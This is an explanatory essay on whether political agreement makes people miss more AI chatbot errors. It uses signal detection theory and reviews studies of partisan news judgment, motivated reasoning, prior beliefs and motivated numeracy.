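# Do people catch fewer AI errors when they agree with the politics of the answer?

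## What detecting an AI error means and how to measure a political asymmetry

People who use AI chatbots have to decide whether to believe each answer. Others check answers as a job. Raters judge answers that developers use to train the systems, testers look for faults before release, and fact-checkers audit the results afterwards. Most of these people have political views of their own, and psychologists who study news have found that people accept a headline more readily when it suits their side. If the same holds for AI answers, people will miss more errors in political answers they like than in ones they dislike, and they will reject some correct answers because they dislike them.

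Republicans and Democrats argue about the US federal deficit, which rose by $217 billion to $1.99 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Suppose a chatbot, asked for that year's deficit, gives the previous year's figure of about $1.77 trillion and adds that the deficit has stopped growing. This error makes the Republicans, who held the White House, look better. A Democrat who reads the answer thinks the number sounds low and looks it up, while a Republican finds it plausible and moves on.

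The case is invented, but chatbots do make this type of mistake. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that they sometimes presented outdated information as current. Politics may not explain the two readers' behaviour, however. The Republican may have been in a hurry, or the Democrat may distrust every number a chatbot produces, including the correct ones. Attributing the difference to politics requires a definition of an error, a definition of agreement, and a measure that separates good judgment from general suspicion.

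### Factual error, slant and disagreement over values

A factual error is a claim about a checkable matter that contradicts the best available evidence. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (Perez Santangelo and Solovey, 2023) defines misinformation in nearly the same way, but also includes statements that distort the evidence. The definition used here excludes distortion because an answer can distort the evidence even when every sentence in it is true.

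A political lean in selection, framing or tone is better called slant, and it can be present even when every stated fact is correct. BNN Bloomberg attributes the larger deficit to tariff refunds and record spending on interest. A chatbot could state the right total but mention only the refunds, which would invite readers to blame the administration that imposed the tariffs. Or it could mention only the interest, which is owed on a debt that governments of both parties ran up. A reader could fairly object to either version without having found an error.

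Omissions are borderline cases between factual error and slant. Full Fact found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Those answers contain a factual error because the missing caveat makes the claim false. If a claim would stay true without the caveat, leaving it out is at most slant.

Disagreements over values are a separate case because data can't settle them. "The deficit is too high" and "Congress should cut spending before it raises taxes" may rest on facts, but two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about what the government owes future taxpayers. When a rater marks such a sentence as wrong, the mark reflects the rater's politics, and there is no error to catch or miss.

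Studies of AI systems define errors differently, and their headline numbers depend on the definition. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported Forum AI's finding that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Apparently, then, more than half of the election answers failed without stating anything false. Tone gave readers little help in spotting failures, because the chatbots often delivered biased or inaccurate information with misleading confidence, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

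Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They note that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect unfairness. This supports treating the two kinds of error separately, since a factual question, such as the size of a deficit, already determines what counts as a correct answer.

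Even factual questions need care. *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026) describes how the research group Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to draw out falsehoods that favour the left or the right, then counted how often four chatbots gave each kind. One question asks in what share of US households with children at least one child goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The answer can be checked only if everyone accepts the same definition of hunger, and people on the left and right may not. Sorting errors by the side they favour is the right approach here, but it works best on claims where both sides would accept the answer key.

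### Agreement with the claim, with the source and with oneself

The Republican in the example went along with the chatbot, and one explanation is that the claim suited them. A *congruent claim* would, if true, favour the judge's political side, and an *incongruent claim* would count against it. The claim of a low deficit is congruent for the Republican and incongruent for the Democrat.

The chatbot itself may also have matched their politics. An AI system is a *congruent source* for someone who thinks it shares their politics and an *incongruent source* for someone who thinks it opposes their politics, whatever answer it gives. For example, a Republican can get a deficit figure that favors their party from a chatbot they consider left-wing, and might trust the figure more because of its source.

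Or perhaps the Republican had already guessed $1.8 trillion, and the chatbot confirmed the guess. This is *prior agreement*, where the AI argues for the answer the judge already gave. It need not be political, since people can be just as pleased to have their guess about the boiling point of ethanol confirmed.

Experiments often fail to separate these. Many studies of false news show participants a headline as it would appear on Facebook, with the outlet's name underneath. Perez Santangelo and Solovey point out that participants can then guess whether the story is true from the outlet's reputation, without weighing the claim. They avoided this by giving 1,353 participants fact-checked statements by Argentine politicians, with no outlet attached. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 US experiments and classed a headline as congruent if its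 content favoured the participant's own party, so congruency there means agreement with the claim. Such a result may not apply to a chatbot with a partisan reputation, or to a rater who has committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

"Asymmetry" is also ambiguous, because researchers use it both for whether people are more lenient toward errors in congruent claims than in incongruent ones, and for whether one party's supporters are better judges than the other's. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* reports a difference between parties, while Sultan and colleagues report both comparisons. Either difference can exist without the other. If Democrats and Republicans were equally lenient toward their own side's falsehoods, there would be a gap between congruent and incongruent claims but none between the parties. From here on, asymmetry means the gap between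 congruent and incongruent claims, unless the text names the parties.

Suppose every wrong answer in a test favours the left, and Democrats miss more of them than Republicans do. Democrats may be lenient towards claims they welcome, or they may be worse at spotting false claims of any sort. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a test in which supporters of both parties judge claims that favour each side.

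### Signal detection theory

Counting caught errors is a poor measure of skill, because a reader who rejected everything a chatbot wrote would catch every error without being able to tell correct statements from incorrect ones. Psychologists had the same problem with hearing tests, where a listener who always reports a tone never misses one. They solved it with signal detection theory, which applies wherever people have to tell two kinds of things apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, jury verdicts and factory inspection among its uses, and Langer and colleagues propose it for human oversight of AI.

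For AI errors, the "signal" is a false claim, and a judge reports it by rejecting the claim. Rejecting a false claim is a *hit*, accepting one is a *miss*, and rejecting a true claim is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of false claims that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the judge rejects. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate together describe the judge's whole performance.

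The theory assumes that every claim raises some doubt in the reader. False claims raise more doubt on average, but some true claims raise more than some false ones. Plotted by how much doubt they raise, true and false claims therefore form two overlapping bell curves. The reader has a threshold of doubt and rejects any claim above it.

*Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the judge tells true claims from false ones, apart from any general readiness to reject. *Response bias*, written c for "criterion", is the position of the threshold relative to the point where the curves cross. Both come from the two rates:

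d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and finds the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area is to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% is to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. A judge who rejects 84% of false claims and 16% of true ones therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A judge who cannot tell true claims from false ones has a d′ of 0.

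When "reject" is the response, a negative c means that the judge leans towards rejecting, and a positive c means that the judge leans towards accepting. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention for language models that audit other models. Many researchers who study news use the opposite convention. For example, *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) treats "true" as the response, so believing a falsehood counts as a false alarm. Switching conventions flips the sign of c but doesn't change d′, so c values from papers with different conventions can't be compared directly.

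A nonzero c is not in itself a fault. Perez Santangelo and Solovey note that the neutral threshold is ideal when true and false claims are equally common, which they seldom are outside the laboratory. Similarly, in the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people do better by leaning towards accepting advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. A threshold that changes with the politics of the claim indicates a political asymmetry. Hubeny and colleagues measure this by comparing each person's thresholds for congruent and incongruent claims, and call the difference "myside bias". It could be caused by motivated reasoning (reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion) or simply by different prior beliefs.

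### A worked example

Suppose a judge reads 400 chatbot claims, 200 congruent with the judge's politics and 200 incongruent. Half of each set is false.

| | Congruent claims | Incongruent claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected (hits), of 100 | 50 | 70 |
| False claims accepted (misses), of 100 | 50 | 30 |
| True claims rejected (false alarms), of 100 | 20 | 38 |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 66% |
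| d′ | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| c | 0.42 | −0.11 |

For the congruent claims, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.20) is −0.842. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 0.84, and multiplying their sum by −0.5 gives a c of 0.42. For the incongruent claims, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.38) is −0.305, so d′ is 0.83 and c is −0.11.

The judge is equally good at telling true from false on both sides, and overall accuracy is almost identical. But the judge catches 20 more errors when they hurt the judge's side than when they help it, and also raises 18 more false alarms. Both differences arise because the judge's threshold for flagging an error is about half a standard deviation lower for unwelcome claims.

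Accuracy can hide such a shift in real data too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The task was not political. Participants who received the AI's recommendations were about as accurate as those who worked alone, and their d′ did not differ significantly, but they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Participants with more relevant knowledge had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different.

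Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is free of response bias only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide. Yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether the curves meet these conditions, but graded answers, such as a six-point scale of confidence, can. Small differences in d′ between congruent and incongruent claims therefore deserve some scepticism when c also differs a lot between them. If a judge rejects all of the false claims or none of the true ones, z is infinite. The usual correction is to add half a response to the counts of hits and false alarms, and one to the numbers of true and false claims. This can noticeably change d′ when each person judges only a handful of claims.

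A more basic problem arises when researchers show people only false claims, because they then can't distinguish better judgment from a greater tendency to reject. With the invented judge, they would see 50 of 100 false congruent claims rejected and 70 of 100 false incongruent ones, and might conclude that people examine unwelcome claims more skilfully. A second judge might have the same hit rates but reject 20 of 100 true congruent claims and only 9 of 100 true incongruent ones. This judge's c is nearly the same for both sets, at 0.42 and 0.41, but d′ rises from 0.84 for congruent claims to 1.87 for incongruent ones. The second judge is better at telling true from false among the other side's claims, while the first only rejects them more readily, yet both reject the same number of false claims.

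Chen and colleagues found the same problem with AI overseers instead of people. Five language models judged another model's recommendations alongside more or less detailed accounts of how it had reached them. The overseers caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, the share of correct answers that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. That model would still have scored very well on a test that contained only flawed answers.

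The distinction also determines which remedies would work. Sultan and colleagues cite work by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham on an intervention that seemed to help people spot misinformation but had actually made them more inclined to call any news false. In an older example, factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items late in a shift. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias, and that remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. Training the first judge to tell true claims from false ones would help, but it would not remove the asymmetry. If d′ rose to 2 on both sides and c stayed the same, the judge would catch about 72 of the 100 congruent errors and 87 of the 100 incongruent ones.

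## How political agreement affects judgments of true and false news

Most of the evidence on political agreement and error detection comes from studies of news headlines. Participants usually see true and false headlines, some favorable to Democrats and some to Republicans, and judge whether each is accurate. The true headlines mostly come from mainstream outlets, and the false ones are mostly stories debunked by fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Because participants judge both kinds, researchers can check whether agreement changes discrimination (how well people tell true headlines from false ones), response bias (how readily they call any headline true), or both.

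### The pooled American experiments

Sultan and colleagues used a single statistical model to analyse 256,337 judgments by 11,561 American Democrats and Republicans from 31 of these experiments. About half of the experiments had no record of which party each headline favoured, so the researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to place every headline on a seven-step scale from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican. For headlines the researchers had already sorted themselves, its classifications matched theirs 88% of the time.

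Participants judged 68% of the headlines correctly and did about equally well on true and false ones. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was 1.19. They were more likely to call a headline true when it suited their politics, whether or not it was true. The shift was 0.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.37). Their ability to tell true from false headlines hardly changed. For headlines that suited their politics, d′ was an estimated 0.10 higher, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.20. There may therefore be no difference or a modest improvement, but a meaningful decline is unlikely.

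The value of c is 0.29 higher for politically congruent headlines than for incongruent ones. As in the worked example, a higher c means that people accept headlines more readily. The 0.29 difference is between headlines two standard deviations apart on the congruence scale, which is roughly the distance between a typical congruent headline and a typical incongruent one.

The paper charts accuracy for congruent and incongruent headlines without printing the percentages, but the model's estimates imply approximate ones. If d′ is the same for both kinds of headline, an average participant would reject about 68% of false congruent headlines and 78% of false incongruent ones, and would wrongly reject about 24% of true congruent headlines and 34% of true incongruent ones. Adding the uncertain gain in d′ changes each figure by less than a percentage point. So participants would reject about ten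 fewer false headlines in every hundred when the headlines agree with their politics, half the difference for the invented judge in the worked example.

A larger review, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), found a similar pattern across 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. It found no evidence that political agreement affected how well people told true news from false, but people were more sceptical of news that went against their politics, by 0.78 standard deviations. The two reviews probably share some experiments, so their results are not fully independent. They differ on whether people generally lean towards rejecting news. Pfänder and Altay's participants were better at recognising false news than true news, while Sultan and colleagues found no overall lean in either direction and wide variation between experiments. The general lean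 seems to depend on the choice of headlines, but both reviews found more scepticism towards news that went against people's politics.

### Larger shifts with more partisan material

The American average may understate the effect of political agreement on judgments of strongly partisan claims. The pool included headlines about health and COVID-19, some of them politically neutral, and any labelling mistakes by GPT-4 would make the difference between congruent and incongruent headlines look smaller.

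Hubeny and colleagues used only headlines with a partisan slant, 20 true and 20 false for each party, in plain black text with no outlet or picture. Their 274 participants found the task hard, with an average d′ of 0.52, and rejected 72% of the false headlines but also 54% of the true ones. The gap between their thresholds for congruent and incongruent headlines was 0.66, more than twice the pooled estimate. If they told true from false equally well for both kinds of headline, these averages imply that they missed roughly 38% of the false headlines that matched their politics and 17% of those that did not.

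Perez Santangelo and Solovey found an even larger effect with statements by Argentine politicians. Their study was a registered report, so the journal accepted the hypotheses and methods before they collected any data. Participants judged 15 true and 15 false statements that the fact-checking organisation Chequeado had rated. A separate group of about 1,200 people scored how well each statement fitted the views of voters for the centre-left and centre-right coalitions. For each standard deviation of political agreement, belief in a statement rose by 0.66 standard deviations, whether it was true or false, and d′ rose by 0.08.

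This 0.66 is not comparable with Hubeny and colleagues' figure, which is a simple difference between two sets of headlines. It covers one standard deviation of agreement, while the pooled American figure of 0.29 covers two, so the Argentine figures need to be doubled for comparison. The Argentine shift is then about 1.3, more than four times the American one, and the gain in d′ is 0.15, which is inside the interval from the pooled data.

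Part of the difference probably comes from the participants. The researchers advertised in the comment sections of news websites to attract committed partisans, and they excluded anyone who would not vote for one of the two main coalitions. The display also matters because it left out the media outlet but showed the politician's name, office and photograph. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a government supporter who accepted a statement by the president liked the claim or simply trusted the president.

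The gain in d′ was not among the registered hypotheses, though its interval excludes zero. *Hungarian, lazy, and biased* similarly reports that people in a representative Hungarian sample told real headlines from fake ones somewhat better when the headlines suited their politics. That result also comes from an analysis that the researchers added afterwards. Perhaps people know more about their own side's news. But Perez Santangelo and Solovey point out that better discrimination does not guarantee better error detection, because a shift in threshold can outweigh it. For example, a judge with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold judges 69% of claims correctly and catches 69% of the errors. If d′ rises to 1.15 while c rises to 0.66, the judge still gets about 68% of claims right but catches only 47% of the errors.

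### Judging in a hurry

If political agreement affected judgments by leading people to answer too quickly, a deadline should increase its effect. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, in which 760 Americans each judged 32 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. About half had six seconds per headline, and the rest had no time limit.

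The deadline lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% and d′ from 1.44 to 1.17. Without a deadline, political congruence moved answers towards "true" by 0.21 standard deviations, and time pressure did not measurably change this shift (estimated change 0.00, interval −0.08 to 0.08). As in the pooled data, congruence had no credible effect on discrimination in either group.

A hurried checker should therefore miss more errors of every kind, without becoming noticeably more partisan. The experiment is weaker evidence about careful checking, because the deadline was mild and both groups made quick judgments. In a pilot with no deadline, the median answer took 6.9 seconds. Someone who spends ten minutes looking up a claim may behave differently.

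### Stories that do not fit their outlet

Readers also have expectations about outlets. Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe of Purdue University examined these in two experiments, published in *Communication Research Reports* as "Partisanship and its effects on metacognitive effort, agreement, and misinformation detection". According to Petrova's *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (2026), participants first chose an outlet from a list that labelled each one as liberal or conservative. They then read a mock story about mask mandates or about critical race theory in schools. The story's liberal or conservative angle was assigned at random, so it sometimes clashed with the outlet they had picked. Every story contained deliberate falsehoods.

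The first experiment compared students who identified with a party to students who did not. The second compared strong and weak partisans among adults from across the country. When a story took the angle partisans expected from the outlet, they reported little mental effort, tended to consider the story accurate and agreed with it. When the angle was unexpected, they reported thinking harder, rated the story less accurate and disagreed with it more. The effects were largest among strong partisans. Petrova describes this as an improvement in spotting false claims.

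The results don't establish that. Without accurate stories for comparison, the study can't rule out that readers simply became more suspicious. Participants also rated the accuracy of the story as a whole, so a low rating does not show that a reader found the fabricated details.

It is also unclear whether surprise caused the results. A conservative who chose a conservative outlet and received a liberal story would have found it both unexpected and unwelcome. If most partisans chose outlets on their own side, the results could be the ordinary effect of political agreement. A conservative story from a liberal outlet would help separate the two explanations, because a conservative reader would find it surprising but welcome. If surprise caused the results, that reader should become more critical too.

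### Left against right

Supporters of both parties favour news that suits their politics. In the pooled data, Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones (d′ lower by 0.42, interval 0.32 to 0.51). They were also slightly more inclined to call any headline true, by 0.12 standard deviations. However, Sultan and colleagues found no credible difference between the parties in the effect of congruence, so Republicans were not measurably more lenient towards their own side.

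Comparisons of how well Democrats and Republicans tell true news from false can depend on which headlines the researchers pick. In the materials for *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, 54 of the 70 false headlines favoured Republicans, and 39 of the 70 true ones favoured Democrats. Suppose people accepted every headline that favoured their own party and rejected every one that favoured the other. Democrats would get 66% right and Republicans 34%, even if neither group had any ability to tell true from false.

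The researchers anticipated this problem and repeated the analysis with 64 of the headlines, 16 true and 16 false favouring each party. On that set, the partisan rule gives both sides 50%. The Democrats among the 500 participants were still better at telling true headlines from false ones, and their advantage was greater on headlines that favoured Republicans. The unequal mixture of headlines therefore does not explain the whole gap. But the pro-Republican headlines could still have been harder to judge, if the false ones were more plausible than the false pro-Democratic headlines or the true ones were more obscure.

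The balanced set also showed an odd pattern in the thresholds for accepting headlines. Republicans tended to accept headlines that favoured Republicans, while Democrats showed little tendency either way on these. Both groups tended to reject headlines that favoured Democrats, with no significant difference between them. At face value, only Republicans were lenient towards their own side, but these pro-Democratic headlines may have sounded unlikely to everyone. The researchers want a replication before anyone draws firm conclusions, and no such difference appeared in the much larger pool.

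A test with politically balanced headlines shows how well each group judges comparable material, but researchers who want to know how many falsehoods each group ends up believing need to use claims that people actually encounter. Those claims may not be balanced, since Sultan and colleagues cite research suggesting that misinformation in the United States more often favours conservative positions. *The political (a)symmetry of metacognitive insight into detecting misinformation* (Geers, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,191 Americans in 12 waves over six months about the political claims then circulating most widely online. Results from such a survey depend on what was circulating at the time.

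Psychologists have had a similar argument about partisan bias in general. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu, Clark and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants in total, on whether people judge otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports their politics. Some experiments asked people to evaluate scientific information, and others policy ideas. Liberals and conservatives were biased to roughly the same degree (UCI School of Social Ecology, *Bias is bipartisan, new meta-analysis finds*), and the pattern held across types of study and political topics (Association for Psychological Science, *Bias Is Blind*).

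Jonathan Baron and John Jost disagreed in "False Equivalence". Ditto and colleagues list three of their criticisms in a reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019). The first is that the selection of studies favoured a finding of equal bias. The second is that the studies measured not bias but rational updating, in which people reasonably judge new information in light of what they already believe. The third is that the discipline is prone to false equivalence between left and right. Ditto and colleagues replied to the first that the studies covered many issues at the centre of current political conflict and compared the two sides fairly. They also urged researchers to avoid broad generalisations about political differences that ignore time and context.

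The dispute matters less for error detection than it first appears. Comparing ratings of identical information measures leniency, not the ability to tell true from false (d′), so the two sides can be equally biased even though Republicans had a lower d′. The criticism about selection is harder to dismiss, because carefully matched experiments cannot show how often each side encounters flawed claims that suit it. The criticism about rational updating concerns why readers are lenient, but readers who accept a false claim miss an error even if their reason is sensible.

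### From headlines to AI answers

The political shift in threshold appeared whether or not the studies showed outlet names or set a deadline, and it appeared for politicians' statements as well as headlines. It would probably also appear when a chatbot makes the claim. Its size is much less certain, since it varied several-fold even among these studies.

Unlike chatbot answers, headlines often carry useful clues about their source. In the pooled data, d′ was 0.44 higher when the headline appeared with its source, and Republicans seemed to benefit more than Democrats. This is partly a comparison between different experiments, but the result makes sense if readers judge stories partly by the outlet's reputation. A chatbot's name may help readers decide how much to trust the system in general, but it can't help them pick out the bad answers, because it appears on correct and incorrect answers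 alike.

Headlines are also short, so a participant judges one claim at a time, whereas a chatbot may give several paragraphs in which one figure is wrong. The reader has to find the error before judging it, and a reader who likes the overall conclusion might not look. Experiments with single headlines cannot measure that kind of inattention. Participants are also asked directly whether each claim is true, while most chatbot users have no one prompting them to doubt the answer.

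The proportion of false claims also matters. Almost all the pooled experiments used equal numbers of true and false headlines. If only 50 of 1,000 claims in a chatbot's answers were false, and people kept the thresholds implied by the pooled data, they would miss about 16 errors if all the claims were congruent and 11 if all were incongruent. But they would wrongly reject about 227 true claims if all were congruent and 320 if all were incongruent. People would probably become more trusting if errors were this rare, so these numbers are only illustrative. Even so, when a system is mostly accurate, the asymmetry may show up mainly as the rejection of correct but unwelcome answers.

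Finally, chatbots answer questions that users word themselves, whereas headlines are not written in reply to the reader. The wording of a question can reflect the user's politics and shape the answer. For example, someone who asks why the deficit has stopped growing assumes that it has. If that is false but the chatbot accepts it and offers reasons, the user has to catch an error that came from their own question.

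## Why agreement lowers scrutiny: motivation, prior knowledge or inattention

The Republican who accepted the chatbot's low deficit figure may have done so because they wanted it to be true, because it fitted what they already believed about the deficit, or because they read it without thinking. Any of these would lead them to miss the error, and psychologists have proposed each as the reason people accept claims that agree with their politics more readily than claims that don't.

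### Three explanations and what they predict

The motivational explanation is that people look for flaws in claims they dislike and accept the ones they like without doing so. In "The Case for Motivated Reasoning" (1990), Ziva Kunda argued that people can't simply believe whatever they want, because they need reasons that would convince an impartial observer, but that their preferences affect which reasons they look for and when they stop looking. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge tested the idea in "Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs" (2006) by giving students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, spent longer on the opposing ones and came up with more objections to them.

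According to the prior-knowledge explanation, people need less evidence for a claim that already seems probable to them, whether or not they want it to be true. This is the rational updating that critics of Ditto and colleagues had in mind. For example, most people would believe a report of rain in Glasgow sooner than a report of snow in Cairo, and this doesn't make them biased.

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand proposed the inattention explanation, arguing that people believe false news mainly because they don't stop to think. In "Lazy, not biased" (2019), they used the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. People who did well on the test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. Kwek, Peh and colleagues started from this explanation in *Distractions, analytical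 thinking and falling for fake news* (2023), a review of 87 articles. They concluded that analytical thinking protects people only when they use it to judge whether the news is true, and that it is too early to dismiss motivated reasoning.

Inattention explains why people miss errors, but it doesn't by itself explain why they miss more of them in answers that match their politics. That also requires readers' first impressions to favour their own side, perhaps because claims from that side sound familiar. If further thought corrects those impressions, people who think more should show a smaller gap between the errors they miss in answers they agree with and in those they don't, and a deadline should widen that gap. In the headline experiment, a six-second deadline did not widen it.

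The other two explanations can also be tested. If motivation causes the gap, it should shrink when people have something to gain from being right, but remain when researchers compare people who held the same factual beliefs beforehand. If prior knowledge causes it, the gap should depend on people's expectations, regardless of their party, and should also appear on nonpolitical subjects.

In the pooled headline experiments, people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones (d′) was if anything slightly higher when the headlines were congruent with their politics. Motivated scrutiny might be expected to have the opposite effect, because people examine unwelcome claims harder. But a headline gives readers little to examine, and those determined to find fault can find it even in a true one.

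### How far prior beliefs can go

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much of the asymmetry could arise without any motive. Suppose that before reading the chatbot's answer, the Republican thinks there is a 60% chance that the deficit has stopped growing, and the Democrat thinks there is a 20% chance. Both have the same opinion of the chatbot. They expect it to say "stopped growing" 80% of the time if that is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If p is the reader's initial probability, the probability after reading "stopped growing" is

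0.8p / [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]

For the Republican this is 0.48/0.56, or 86%, and for the Democrat it is 0.16/0.32, or 50%. The answer multiplied the odds by four for both readers.

Suppose instead that the chatbot had correctly said that the deficit was still growing. By the same reasoning, the Republican would be 73% sure that this was true and the Democrat 94% sure. If both accept a claim only when they are at least 75% sure of it, the Democrat judges both claims correctly, but the Republican accepts the false congruent claim (a miss) and rejects the true incongruent one (a false alarm). The Republican makes both errors without wanting either claim to be true.

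This makes the Republican consistent, but whether the 60% was reasonable depends on where it came from. It may have come from years of following budget figures, from getting news mostly from friendly sources, or from earlier wishful thinking. So even if the prior-knowledge explanation is right, motivation may have shaped the earlier belief.

Six of the pooled headline experiments asked participants whether they had seen each headline before. Participants were more inclined to answer "true" to familiar headlines, by 1.03 standard deviations, whether or not the headlines were true. People probably also see more of the news that suits their side. Sultan and colleagues therefore warn that familiarity may explain part, or even all, of the congruence effect.

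### The capital punishment studies

"Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization" (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, is the classic experiment. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against, and gave each of them two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method produced which result, so neither side could prefer a study merely because its method was better.

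Students on each side judged the study that supported their view to be better conducted and more convincing. They found real weaknesses in the other study but forgave similar ones in the study they liked. After reading both, each side reported holding its original view on capital punishment more strongly than at the start.

Prior beliefs can explain the first result. Suppose a supporter of capital punishment is 80% sure that it deters murder, and thinks any given study is equally likely to be sound (and right 95% of the time) or worthless (and right half the time). This supporter should put the chance that a study is sound at 61% if it finds deterrence and 32% if it finds none. A surprising result is evidence that something went wrong in the study, just as a reading of 60°C in London is evidence that the thermometer is broken.

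The second result is harder to explain this way. In the same calculation, the two opposite findings cancel out, so the supporter should still be at 80%. To become more certain, they would have to use their prior belief twice, first to discount the unwelcome study and then to decide what the two studies show together. However, the evidence that the students became more certain was their own reports of how their views had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, people again reported becoming more extreme, but ratings taken before and after showed no clear shift.

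The experiment also had no correct answer, so it could show leniency but could not count misses.

### Whether better reasoners are more biased

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used a task that does have a correct answer. They asked 1,111 American adults to read a small table of invented data. Some saw the results of a trial of a skin cream. Others saw what happened to crime in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns, compared with cities that did not. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers for one version:

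| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The data favour the ban, because crime fell in 25% of the cities that had one (75 of 298) and in only 16% of the others (21 of 128). At a glance the ban looks like a failure, because crime rose in 223 of the cities that had one, far more than the 75 where it fell. That is also more than the 107 cities without a ban where crime rose, but many more cities had a ban. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings and kept the numbers the same, which reversed the correct answer.

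Of all participants, 59% got the task wrong. People who scored higher on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) did better on the skin-cream version, where about three-quarters of the top tenth answered correctly. On the gun-control version, only 57% of the top tenth did.

Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it fit their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues proposed that numerate people use their skill selectively. On this account, a numerate Democrat who glances at the table above and sees bad news about gun control looks again and works out the percentages, while a numerate Republican sees good news and stops there.

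They called this *motivated numeracy* and argued that it makes sense for the individual, because one person's mistaken view of gun control has no effect on crime, but a view that offends their friends can do them considerable harm. If the same happened with AI answers, the errors people catch would depend most on their politics among the most capable checkers, and hiring more capable checkers would make the bias worse.

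The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the result was always uncertain, and most later studies have not reproduced it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent team that found the same pattern (in Australia), six that did not and three that had mixed results. For example, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave immigration data to 746 Western Europeans and found no greater polarisation among the highly numerate.

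The original researchers replied that small samples of easily recruited volunteers might not represent ordinary partisans. So Stagnaro and colleagues used a random sample of 2,355 Americans, after confirming with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They kept the numbers from the gun-control table and added four other topics, including health care and illegal immigration.

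Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped almost exactly as much when the answer didn't suit their politics as when it did. Skilled checkers should therefore catch more errors whether or not they agree with the answer, but still miss more when they agree. On gun control, however, agreement seemed to matter mainly for people with below-average numeracy. It made a 19-point difference among them and a 2-point difference, indistinguishable from zero, among the rest.

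The same experiment also compared the influence of prior knowledge and political identity. When the researchers controlled for what participants already believed about the policy's effects, the advantage for answers that matched participants' politics fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Agreement with prior beliefs added a further 6 points. This is some of the best evidence that prior beliefs don't fully explain the advantage. It isn't proof, because any error in measuring those beliefs would leave some of their influence in the 8.1 points.

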